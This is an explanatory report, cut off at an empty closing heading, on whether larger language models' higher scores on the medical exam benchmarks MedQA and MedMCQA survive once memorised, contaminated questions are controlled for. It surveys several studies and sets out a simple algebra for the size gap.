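# Do larger language models still score higher on medical exams when contamination is controlled?

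## Medical exam benchmarks, model size and contamination

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it and can then answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers usually test its medical knowledge with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The best-known medical benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions from doctors' exams. Larger models nearly always score higher on these than smaller ones from the same developer. But the questions have been on the public internet for years, many with their answers, so a larger model could lead because it remembers more of them from its training text. It could also lead because it has more medical ability or is better at picking the right option from how the options are written. The question is how much of the lead remains when models can't benefit from remembering the questions.

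Whether contamination explains the score gap between large and small models matters to a hospital choosing which to install. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *From Small to Large* that patient data generally cannot leave an institution's control, so clinical teams can often use only a system that runs on the hospital's own machines and complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Small models with downloadable weights make this possible because they run on hardware a hospital already owns and need no outside connection for patient data. Nananukul and Kejriwal expect rural and community hospitals to benefit most, since they have the least access to specialists. Such a hospital might find that a large model it cannot host scores 12 points higher than a small one it can. If the gap reflects medical knowledge, the small model will make mistakes on patients that the large one would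 have avoided. But if the large model scored higher only because it remembered exam questions, the hospital loses nothing useful by choosing the small one. Contamination can also make the gap look smaller than it is, when the small model's own score is inflated by remembered questions. Anyone comparing models on a public leaderboard faces the same uncertainty.

### MedQA and MedMCQA

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a collection of board exam questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The relevant part here is the US one, often labelled MedQA-USMLE after the United States Medical Licensing Examination. It has 12,723 questions, split at random into 80% for training models, 10% for development and 10% (1,273 questions) for testing. Some come from real exams and some from mock tests, and all were free to read online. Of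 100 sampled questions, 98 described a patient and then asked for a diagnosis, a treatment, an examination or a mechanism, while the other two asked for a single piece of knowledge. To stay within fair use of copyrighted material, the team shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four.

One of their examples, much shortened, describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days and recently had unprotected sex while travelling. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The candidate has to choose the most likely cause from chlamydia, lupus, and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and syphilis. The correct answer is chlamydia. The full question also mentions his diabetes and his mother's arthritis, which don't help to answer it.

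MedMCQA is larger and its questions are much shorter. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, assembled 193,155 questions in 21 subjects from Indian sources. The training split holds mock exams and online test series. The validation split holds 4,183 questions from NEET PG, an entrance exam for postgraduate medical training, and the test split holds 6,150 from AIIMS PG, another such exam. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, describe these questions as often more centred on knowledge than the US questions, which lean towards problem-solving. For example, a MedMCQA item that Nananukul and Kejriwal reproduce asks which statement is true of the lower second milk molar, with options about the relative size of its cusps. Typing errors have garbled the options, a known fault in part of the set. The benchmark is still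 used in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests.

The answers to the MedMCQA test split are not public, so researchers have to submit a model's answers to the official leaderboard to get a score. Most work therefore reports results on the validation split, whose answers are published, and often on only a sample of it. Liévin and colleagues used 1,000 validation questions, and Nananukul and Kejriwal used the same 1,000.

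| | MedQA (US part) | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Source | US licensing exam, real and mock questions | Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests |
| Questions used for scoring | 1,273 (test split) | up to 4,183 (validation split), often 1,000 |
| Typical question | patient case, about 117 words | single fact, about 14 words |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Human passing score | 60% | 50% |
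| Human expert score | 87% | 90% |

### Where the human scores come from

Liévin and colleagues compiled the human figures in the table, and later papers, including Nananukul and Kejriwal's, reuse them. The figures are rougher than they look, because nobody obtained them by testing doctors on the benchmark questions. Jin and colleagues deliberately gave no human score for MedQA because examinees vary too much, with the best students earning almost full marks and the weakest failing.

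The 60% for passing matches the USMLE programme's statement that examinees typically need about 60% of items correct, though the exact share varies by exam and version. This is a low bar for people who have been to medical school. In 2025, 91% of examinees from US schools that grant the MD degree passed Step 1, the first exam in the series, according to USMLE performance data. The 87% for experts very probably comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which put the 95th percentile of real test-takers on the licensing exams at around 87%. The "expert" is thus a very good exam candidate rather than an experienced physician. Models also have better odds when guessing, because MedQA questions have four options and the original US questions had five.

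For MedMCQA, the 90% is the average mark that Pal and colleagues give for "merit candidates", again the top of the field. The 50% passing score is harder to match to a real exam. In the 2025 round of NEET PG, the ordinary qualifying cut-off was the 50th percentile, which was 276 marks out of 800, or 34.5%, according to the Indian examining board (NBEMS, 2026). Marks also do not convert directly into the share of correct answers. One cut-off in the same notice is minus 40, so the exam must deduct marks for errors. The expert scores are usable as rough landmarks, but the 50% passing score for MedMCQA does not correspond to a standard that candidates face.

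### Model size and how accuracy is counted

Model size means the number of parameters, which are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. An ordinary, "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so its size can be given as total parameters or as active parameters per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active parameters.

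Total and active parameter counts can rank models differently. Qwen 3.5 9B is dense, so all 9 billion of its parameters are active. Qwen 3.5 35B has 35 billion parameters but only 3 billion active, so it is nearly four times as large by total count and a third as large by active count. Total parameters determine how much memory a hospital's machine needs and limit how much text and how many facts a model can store. Active parameters determine how much computation goes into each token. For some leading models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the developer publishes neither count, so the only guide to size is that the company sells it as the larger product.

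Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the answer key. Hendrycks and colleagues took the model's choice to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability as the next token. Many later researchers let the model write out its reasoning first and then extract the letter of its final answer. The size gap is the larger model's accuracy minus the smaller model's on the same questions, in percentage points.

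Exam scores include lucky guesses and sampling error. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 60% then corresponds to a *k* of about 47%, and a score of 87% to about 83%. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 95% interval is therefore about ±1.8 points for a score of 87% on MedQA's 1,273 questions, and about ±2.5 points for 80% on 1,000 MedMCQA questions. Small differences on a leaderboard are often just sampling error.

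### Three routes to a correct answer

The blind guess in that formula is an idealisation, and so is the assumption that any score above the guessing level reflects medical knowledge. Nananukul and Kejriwal observe that a model may reason through a case, recognise the answer among the choices, or recall a question from its training data, and that it gets the same score whichever it does.

A model can answer exam questions correctly through medical ability, which the exam is meant to measure, by knowing the relevant facts and applying them to the case. There is direct, though old, evidence that models do some of this. A physician on Liévin and colleagues' team read 50 step-by-step solutions by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Sixteen ended in the right answer, and 14 of those contained correct medical knowledge. Yet four of the 16 also showed wrong or insufficient knowledge,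 and two contained a faulty step of reasoning, so a right answer did not guarantee sound knowledge and reasoning. Medical ability could well grow with size, because a model with more parameters has room for more facts, including rare ones, and may combine them more reliably.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Memorisation means the model has stored training text that lets it reproduce a question or its answer. Contamination makes memorisation possible but does not guarantee it, since a model may be trained on a question only once among trillions of words and retain nothing usable. Both benchmarks are exposed to contamination because their compilers took much of the material from open websites and the finished sets have since been available for download. The MedMCQA download includes written explanations as well as answers.

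The compilers did guard against a narrower leak, from their own training questions into their own test questions. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates. Pal and colleagues went further because exams tend to repeat similar questions from year to year. They divided the data by exam and dropped any validation or test question whose wording was more than 90% similar to another's. Neither step keeps the test questions out of a model's training data if its developer collects the whole web. Size could matter here too, because the capacity that lets a larger model store more facts can also let it store more exact wording, perhaps after fewer exposures.

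A shortcut is a cue in the options or wording that gives away the answer to someone who has no medical knowledge and hasn't seen the question before. The crudest cue is position. In the MedQA test split, the right answer is A in 353 of 1,273 questions and D in only 265, so a program that always answered A would score 27.7%, just under 3 points above chance. Subtler cues help more. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample question about which step a beating heart muscle cell most directly needs in order to relax. Three options describe ions flowing into the cell, and the correct one describes calcium flowing out. A candidate who knew no physiology might pick it because it is the odd one out. Larger models may detect more of these cues because they are better at finding patterns in text. Cocchieri and colleagues report that some large models exceed 50% accuracy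 when shown only the options, twice what guessing would give. They attribute this to patterns in the options, but it could also be partly memory, if a model has stored the set of options together with its answer. The result alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

A raw score gap between a larger and a smaller model has at least three possible explanations. If the larger model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the smaller one answers 78, the larger model may have worked out 12 more cases, memorized 12 more answers, or done some of each. A model can also have memorized a question and know the medicine behind it, in which case removing the memory would not lower its score. Proof that a question was in the training data therefore does not show that the score is too high.

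### Learning medicine and having seen the test

Some of what a model retains from training is fair to use on an exam, just as medical students rely on what they remember from textbooks. Jin and colleagues collected 18 English textbooks along with their US questions and asked two physicians whether the books contained enough evidence to answer a sample of 100. The physicians found enough evidence for 88. A model trained on those books would therefore have a legitimate basis for answering most of the benchmark.

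The young man with painful urination shows the difference. *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, notes that at least a third of men with a chlamydial infection of the urethra have no evident signs, but that these men generally have white cells in their urine. A model that has learned this passage must still apply it to the case, but it can also apply it to patients with a different age, travel history and family history. Memorizing this case with the answer "chlamydia" would help it answer only this case.

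Teaching material is harder to distinguish from leaked test items with MedMCQA. When a question has a dozen words and tests one fact, the textbook sentence stating that fact may be nearly identical to the question, so a model that has learned the sentence has almost learned the test item. Practice questions make the distinction harder still for both benchmarks. A mock exam on a revision website may test the same fact in slightly different words, and whether that counts as teaching material or a leaked test item depends on how similar the wording is.

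## How exam scores rise with model size before any control

On the original exam questions, larger models have outscored smaller ones in the same family by anywhere from a few points to more than 30, and some small models now beat far larger ones from other developers.

### PaLM at three sizes

Google's PaLM, announced in 2022, allows an unusually clean early comparison of model sizes because Google trained the same dense design at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), which Singhal, Azizi and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, reports the scores of all three on MedQA and MedMCQA. The team also tested Flan-PaLM, a version given instruction tuning, or further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Each prompt showed the model five solved examples before the question.

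| Accuracy (%) | 8B | 62B | 540B | Size gap, 8B to 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, MedQA | 25.7 | 40.9 | 58.9 | 33.2 |
| Flan-PaLM, MedQA | 35.4 | 46.1 | 60.3 | 24.9 |
| PaLM, MedMCQA | 26.7 | 43.4 | 54.5 | 27.8 |
| Flan-PaLM, MedMCQA | 34.5 | 46.2 | 56.5 | 22.0 |

The smallest PaLM model did little better than guessing on either MedQA or MedMCQA. Each roughly eightfold increase in parameters added between 10 and 18 points. Singhal and colleagues say Flan-PaLM 540B scored more than 14 points higher than the 62B version and more than 24 higher than the 8B version. That is true on MedQA, but on MedMCQA the differences are 10.3 and 22.0 points.

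All three PaLM models were trained once on the same 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, news, code and conversations. Any exam question in that text appeared equally often in each model's training, so a difference in exposure can't explain why the larger models scored higher. Memorisation still could, because the 540B model may have retained more from the same single pass. MedMCQA came out within weeks of PaLM, so the finished dataset is unlikely to have been in the training text, but the websites its questions came from may have been.

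Instruction tuning raised the 8B model's MedQA score by 9.7 points and the 540B model's by only 1.4, which cut the size gap by a quarter. The small model had probably been losing marks because it followed the test's format poorly, so this part of the gap had little to do with medical knowledge or memory of the exam. Flan-PaLM 540B's score also rose from 60.3% to 67.6%, with no change in model size, when the team had it write 11 separate solutions to each question and took the most common answer. That gain is about half of what going from 62B to 540B had added.

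Even among early models, size was a poor predictor of scores when comparing models from different developers. PubMedGPT, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers, scored 50.3% on MedQA, while Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, scored 44.4%. GPT-Neo, a general model the same size as PubMedGPT, scored 33.3%. Specialised text may not fully explain PubMedGPT's lead, since developers at that time often fine-tuned small models on MedQA's own training questions.

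### Newer model families

The rise with size persists in recent models. *Medmarks* covers 61 of them and ranks them by win rate instead of accuracy. For each test, the win rate is the share of the other models that a model beats, with a tie counting as half. The overall figure averages this over 19 tests with checkable answers and gives the larger tests somewhat more weight. It rises with every step up in size in these families:

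| Family (developer) | Win rate by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, reasoning versions (Alibaba) | 4B: 0.489; 8B: 0.502; 14B: 0.537; 235B: 0.603 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 4B: 0.321; 12B: 0.438; 27B: 0.461 |
| Ministral 3 Instruct (Mistral) | 3B: 0.393; 8B: 0.444; 14B: 0.476 |
| gpt-oss, medium effort (OpenAI) | 20B: 0.520; 120B: 0.577 |
| Olmo 3 Think (Allen Institute for AI) | 7B: 0.413; 32B: 0.502 |

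Win rates don't convert into percentage points, and very small differences in accuracy can move a model up the ranking. *Medmarks* reports an average accuracy across all its models of 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA. The MedQA average is almost 20 points higher than PaLM 540B's score, although most of the models have 40 billion parameters or fewer. Three years of better training raised scores more than scaling PaLM from 62 to 540 billion parameters did.

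The gap between large and small models also depends on how hard the test is. It was widest on the easy part of MedConceptsQA, which tests knowledge of the codes hospitals use to record diagnoses. Models above 40 billion parameters averaged 94.5% there, and those below 7 billion averaged 41.4%. Knowing these codes mostly requires memorizing a long list, and extra parameters should help most with that. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with about ten options each, the larger models averaged roughly 29% and the smaller ones roughly 15%.

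Scores can fail to rise with model size when questions are very hard. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) tested 77 models from 1 billion parameters upwards on 100 questions each from MedQA and MedMCQA. The questions came from a collection whose compilers kept only those that fewer than half of their test systems got right. The options had no letters, and models had to write out the full text of their answer. On the MedQA questions, Gemma 3 scored 27.3% with 1 billion parameters and 19.0% with 27 billion. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored 16.3%, while choosing at random scored 23.0%.

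A 70B model probably scores below chance here because the compilers removed questions that capable systems get right. Many of the remaining questions have a plausible wrong answer, which a model that knows some medicine may choose more often than one that guesses. The samples are also small. With 100 questions, the 95% interval around a score of 25% extends more than 8 points either way. These results are weak evidence about the size gap on the full benchmarks, but they do show that a larger model isn't better on every subset of questions.

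### Reasoning training as a rival to size

Size did make a large difference on the same hard questions for models with medical and reasoning training. Reasoning training teaches a model to write out its reasoning at length before it answers, often by rewarding correct solutions. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model trained this way, scored 18.3% on the MedQA subset at 7 billion parameters and 46.0% at 72 billion. Merenda and colleagues conclude that size contributes but that substantial gains require training aimed at reasoning.

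OpenAI's gpt-oss models allow a more direct comparison of size and reasoning, because users can set how much they reason. In *Medmarks*, going from low to high effort raised the 20B model's win rate from 0.482 to 0.536, while the 120B model reached 0.552 at low effort. More reasoning therefore closed most of the gap between the two models at low effort. Reasoning training doesn't always help, however. The reasoning version of the 3B Ministral model had a lower win rate than the ordinary version.

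Medical training closed less of the gap. It raised Gemma 3 4B from 0.321 to about 0.378, while the 27B model scored 0.461 without it. Across model families, good training can outweigh a large difference in size. The 4B reasoning version of Qwen3, for example, ranks just above the 70B Hermes 4.

### DeepSeek-R1 at 70 and 671 billion parameters

The largest of these surveys includes an exception to the pattern of scores rising with model size. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, on 326,100 multiple-choice questions from 93 datasets. Its main score is the plain average of a model's accuracies on the 93 datasets. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose models all have reasoning training, this average rises up to 70 billion parameters and then falls.

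| DeepSeek-R1 model | Average over 93 datasets (%) | US exam questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.3 | not reported |
| 8B | 69.5 | 54.6 |
| 14B | 76.1 | 69.5 |
| 32B | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| 70B | 81.8 | 95.5 |
| 671B (37B active) | 76.0 | 97.0 |

The 70B model scores 5.8 points higher than the 671B model (95% interval 4.0 to 7.6), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap varies widely with exam level. The 70B model leads on all 32 datasets for chief physicians, the highest grade in the Chinese system, by an average of 13.3 points, but the 671B model leads by 3.7 points on the entry-level licensing exams.

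Bi and colleagues suggest that the larger model may score lower because it has only 37 billion active parameters, or because the 70B model had more medical training, but they have no evidence to decide between these explanations. The two models also differ in design. As the model names in Merenda and colleagues' tables indicate, the smaller R1 models are distilled, meaning that DeepSeek trained existing models on text written by the full R1. The 7B, 14B and 32B versions started as Qwen models from Alibaba, and the 70B version as a Llama model. The three Qwen-based models are the closest thing here to a same-developer series, and their accuracy rises with size, from 58.3% to 79.0%.

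The reversal among the largest models did not recur on English questions in the other study. On the hard MedQA subset, a later version of the full R1 scored 54.0% and the distilled 70B model scored 33.3%. Sampling error would not normally produce a 21-point difference, even with only 100 questions.

Bi and colleagues also report that reasoning-trained models lead general ones, including larger ones, by 20 to 40 points. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning averaged 73.1%, beating the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their comparison of family averages (68.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 42.1% for Qwen2.5 and 35.1% for Llama) is weak support, because the Qwen2.5 family includes models as small as 0.5 billion parameters and the Llama family includes models from 2023.

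### Chinese questions and cut-off answers

Of the 326,100 questions, 325,647 are in Chinese, so the average score depends on command of Chinese as well as medical ability. This greatly affects the comparison between reasoning and size. Phi-4-reasoning beat Llama 3.1 405B by 72.5% to 52.0% on the Chinese exams, but only by 95.5% to 95.0% on the US exam questions. Two other reasoning-trained models, Magistral 24B and ExaOne Deep 32B, scored 89.0% and 85.0% on the US questions, below Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger general model.

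The English scores also have problems. Bi and colleagues used 453 English questions, some from the US exam and the rest from a kidney journal. The journal scores are all multiples of 1/79, which implies 79 kidney questions and leaves 374 from the US exam. But the published US scores of five of the ten leading models don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 374. All five would fit a set of 200 questions. These five models include the 70B and 671B versions of R1, while the scores of the 8B, 14B and 32B versions do fit 374. The 18-point jump between the 32B and 70B models may therefore come partly from a change of questions. R1 70B and Phi-4-reasoning also have identical scores on both English sets, to two decimal places, which could be a copying error.

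Bi and colleagues also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens and counted it as wrong if the limit cut it off before the model had chosen an option. This penalises reasoning-trained models most, because they write the longest answers, so their lead over general models may be larger than it looks. *Medmarks* allowed about 32,000 tokens, and only seven of its 61 models reached that limit in 1% or more of their answers. GLM 4.7, one of the best open models there, averaged about 2,700 tokens per answer, so a 2,048-token limit would have cut off many of its answers.

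The limit could also have contributed to the 671B model's poor result, but it probably can't explain all of it. Bi and colleagues did not count cut-off answers, but they report that 99.2% of the R1 family's responses had the required format, so the limit could have cut off at most 0.8%. If all the faulty responses from the family's seven models came from the 671B model, they would make up about 5.6% of its answers, nearly its whole deficit of 5.8 points. If they were spread more evenly, much of the deficit would remain unexplained.

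Qwen3 235B scored only 55.1% on the Chinese exams, 23 points below QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from the same company. Yet its reasoning version was the second-best open model in *Medmarks*. Such a low score on questions in its developer's own language may reflect how Bi and colleagues ran the test more than the model's medical ability.

### The argument that memorisation is not the main cause

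Bi and colleagues argue that memorisation is not the main reason for their rankings. They also say they can't rule out contamination, because developers have not documented the training data of the 172 models well enough for anyone to check it for overlap.

The researchers' main evidence comes from exam dates. Models averaged 39.6% accuracy on the Chinese licensing exams of 2017 to 2020 and 46.9% on those of 2021 to 2024, and 157 of 168 models did better on the newer exams. The researchers reason that if models were mostly recalling questions, they should do better on the older exams, because those questions have circulated for longer. The ranking of the models hardly changed between the two periods, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

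This comparison doesn't separate questions the models could have seen from questions they couldn't, because most of the models came out in 2024 or 2025 and their training data could contain exams from 2021 or 2022 as well as older ones. The newer exams may also be easier, as Bi and colleagues acknowledge. The stable ranking doesn't rule out contamination, because it would also appear if larger models had memorized more of the questions from both periods.

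The claim that the questions were hard to find online is weaker still. In their discussion, Bi and colleagues write that the Chinese exams "have not been systematically released online" and that most of the content came from official archives. But in their methods section, they write that the questions came from publicly released practice materials and archives that had entered the public domain. Their US questions come from MedQA, which is also public.

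They also point to the lead of the reasoning-trained models. Any model could have memorized questions that were in its training data, so memory alone should not favour one kind of training so strongly. This is a reasonable argument that memory isn't the only cause, but it doesn't show that the lead comes from better medical reasoning. In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a trained classifier to sort the questions of 11 biomedical benchmarks, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and found that only 32.8% need multi-step reasoning. If the Chinese exams are similar, going from 0% to 100% on such questions would raise a model's overall score by only 33 points. A lead of 20 to 40 points therefore probably includes better recall as well. Writing out its working may help a model recall facts, and might also help it recall memorized questions.

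The last argument compares exams of different levels. Models often scored higher on the chief-physician exams than on the entry-level ones, and Bi and colleagues think that the advanced exams are less likely to be in training data, though they did not measure how widely either kind circulates. If they are right, their results for R1 suggest that the larger model may owe part of its score to memorisation. The 671B model beats the 70B one on the licensing exams, which would be more likely to be in training data, but loses on the chief-physician exams. However, the two models also differ in design and origin, which could produce the same pattern without memorisation.

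## What a test that controls for contamination has to measure

Exam dates and model rankings could not show how much of the larger models' lead comes from memory. A direct test compares a larger and a smaller model on the original questions, then compares the same two models on questions where remembering the originals helps less or not at all. The size gap *G* is the larger model's lead on the original questions, and the controlled size gap *C* is its lead on the other questions. Memorisation explains the larger model's lead only to the extent that *C* is smaller than *G*.

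Suppose a larger model scores 90% and a smaller one 78%, so *G* is 12 points. If they score 80% and 74% on the controlled questions, *C* is 6 points, and memory could account for half of the lead. If they instead score 80% and 68%, both have lost 10 points, possibly because both had memorised questions, but *C* is still 12 points. A drop in accuracy, however large, therefore doesn't show whether the larger model still scores higher.

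Some simple algebra shows what else can move the gap. Let *s* be the score a model would get on the original questions without any memory of them, and *m* the points that memory adds. With 1 for the larger model and 2 for the smaller,

*G* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) + (*m*₁ − *m*₂).

A control that removed all memory and changed nothing else would give *C* = *s*₁ − *s*₂, and *G* − *C* would be exactly the larger model's extra benefit from memory. But most controls also make the questions harder or easier. If the added difficulty costs the models *d*₁ and *d*₂ points, then

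*G* − *C* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) + (*d*₁ − *d*₂).

A researcher observes only *G* and *C*, and can't tell the two brackets apart without separate evidence about difficulty.

The memory term can be negative. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared 13 benchmarks with the training text of seven models. In around half of the combinations of model and benchmark, larger models gained more from the overlap. On some benchmarks where larger models scored very well, they gained less than smaller ones, probably because they could answer most of the questions anyway. Removing the contamination from such a benchmark would make *C* larger than *G*.

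### Five kinds of control

Controls differ in which part of the question they change, and so in which memories they make useless.

| What changes | Memory that no longer helps | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Order or labels of the options | The letter of the answer | Logical order of the options, sense of "all of the above" |
| Wording | The exact text | Reading difficulty, size of numbers, sometimes the meaning |
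| Correct answer | The original answer | Familiarity of the format, number of defensible options |
| Presence of options | The letter and the set of options | Chance of a lucky guess, method of grading |
| Whole question | The question and its answer | Topic, difficulty and quality |

Reordering the answer options is the mildest change. It works against a model that has memorized the correct letter, such as "C", but not one that has memorized the answer's text, such as "chlamydia". Average scores suggest that reordering leaves difficulty unchanged. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling the options changed two models' average accuracy on six datasets by less than one point. Individual answers are much less stable. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 questions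 from MMLU, a 57-subject benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues. Depending on the model, between 20% and 55% of answers changed at least once. Shuffling can also damage a question. Hanna and Feng counted 78 questions with an option such as "all of the above", which makes little sense at the top of a list. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, found that more than 95% of MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as numbers by size, and that shuffling lowered accuracy most on problem-solving subjects.

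Rewording a question makes memorized wording less useful, but a model may also have stored the question's content in a form that survives a paraphrase. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), detecting that kind of memory requires genuinely new questions. Rewording can also change a question's difficulty without anyone noticing. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 school mathematics problems and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Most models did worse on the variants, and the paper concluded that they lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four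 of the eight.

*GSM-Symbolic* reported significant results for nearly all its models, but its test treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. A score of 80% on 100 problems has a 95% interval of about ±8 points, so the reanalysis is more convincing. However, the reanalysis covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the largest ones. Changing the details of medical questions could similarly affect their difficulty in ways that are easy to miss. For example, making a patient 70 instead of 30 changes which diseases are likely, even if the answer key stays the same.

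Changing the correct answer makes it even harder for a model to answer from memory. *Hubble* (2025), which trained a family of models on data with planted test items, checked whether training on an item helped with a minimally altered version of it. It did not help on WinoGrande, a test of pronouns in which a small edit reverses the answer. Medical questions are harder to edit this way, and an easier method is to replace the correct option with "none of the above". This leaves the case unchanged, but the model has to reject all the other options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a teachers' rubric that counts "none of the above" as a flaw in question writing. A model might fail such an item because of the format, even if it has the medical knowledge the question is meant to test.

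Removing the answer options prevents lucky guesses, but a grader must then decide whether each free-text answer matches the key. Hanna and Feng had models answer without seeing the options and used a language model to match each answer to an option. Compared with ordinary multiple choice, accuracy changed by −0.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini, +0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and −5.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a program matched the answers by text similarity instead, accuracy fell sharply for all the models. The grading method alone can therefore change the gap between two models.

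Researchers can also do the reverse and show only the options. A model that still answers correctly may be using a shortcut, remembering the item, or inferring the question from the options. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can as the odd one out, or it could work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer that. Balepur and colleagues count an item as having a shortcut only if models answer it correctly from the options alone and fail to guess the question.

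### The trade-off between blocking memory and keeping the test the same

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, measured how well 20 ways of altering a benchmark work. They took ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters that had passed three contamination checks, then deliberately trained each one on the original questions. Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the alteration. Resistance is the share of altered questions on which a model gets the same result before and after the deliberate contamination. These are their averages for MMLU under the milder of two training recipes:

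| Alteration | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Spelling errors added | 0.927 | 0.883 |
| Options reordered | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| Six changes to wording and options combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New recall questions based on the old ones | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Contamination changed the result on 11.8% of unaltered questions. Reordering reduced this only to 10.9%, while new recall questions reduced it to 2.9%. But the new questions also changed the clean models' results on about a third of the items, so they were no longer the same test. Some alterations were faulty. For example, the combined method took a question from another benchmark, "At what age can you vote?", and made it about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

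The clean models may have had some contamination. All three checks look for signs of it in a model's behaviour, and Singh and colleagues cite evidence that such methods are unreliable without a search of the training data. The trade-off probably holds anyway, because deliberate contamination also raised the models' scores on a benchmark about fictional entities that was too new for them to have seen beforehand. Fixes for other problems can have similar side effects. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, adds options that a language model wrote to be wrong, but Balepur and colleagues found that some were implausible and others were correct.

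### GSM1k and the work of matching difficulty

Replacing every question does the most to prevent models from answering from memory, but *C* then depends heavily on whether the new questions are as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made an early and careful attempt to match difficulty in school mathematics. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitates the public benchmark GSM8k. People wrote all the problems without help from language models, at a cost of about $180,000 including checks.

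Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. The team chose the step counts to match their distribution in GSM8k. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a further audit. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

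Three checks compared the new problems with the old ones. In the first, 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of a set of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. In the second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from the old set and 4.36 from the new. With so few people and problems, this check could have missed a moderate difference. In the third, models trained only on text from before GSM8k existed scored about the same on both sets. This is weak evidence because the largest version of GPT-2, one of these models, solved less than 1% of either set.

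Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 8 points and very little change for the leading models. Their full results also allow a comparison of *G* and *C*, which was not their main concern:

| Smaller and larger model | GSM8k scores (%) | *G* | GSM1k scores (%) | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B and 70B | 75.2, 91.4 | 16.2 | 69.0, 90.0 | 21.0 |
| Yi Chat, 6B and 34B | 43.7, 68.5 | 24.8 | 35.7, 65.0 | 29.3 |
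| Phi-3 128k, mini and medium | 75.7, 86.9 | 11.2 | 74.6, 82.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemma, 2B and 7B | 18.5, 51.9 | 33.4 | 17.0, 47.6 | 30.6 |

The gap widened for two pairs and narrowed for the other two, but most of these changes could be chance. Each change combines the sampling errors of four scores, giving a margin of roughly ±4 to ±5 points, and only the Llama 3 change of 4.8 points is just outside its margin. Changing the prompt had about as large an effect. With different worked examples before each problem, the Llama 3 gap widened only from 13.3 to 14.8 points, and the Phi-3 gap widened from 5.2 to 9.3 instead of narrowing.

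A wider gap on new questions doesn't prove that the smaller model had memorised more. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) rebuilt two image-recognition tests by closely following the original procedures. All models scored lower on the new images, but the better ones lost less, so each point of advantage on the old test became more than a point on the new one. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images, not to models having adapted to the old test. In the algebra above, *d*₁ was smaller than *d*₂. A new medical exam that is slightly harder than the old one could widen the gap in the same way and hide a real effect of memorisation.

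### Guessing can look like memorisation

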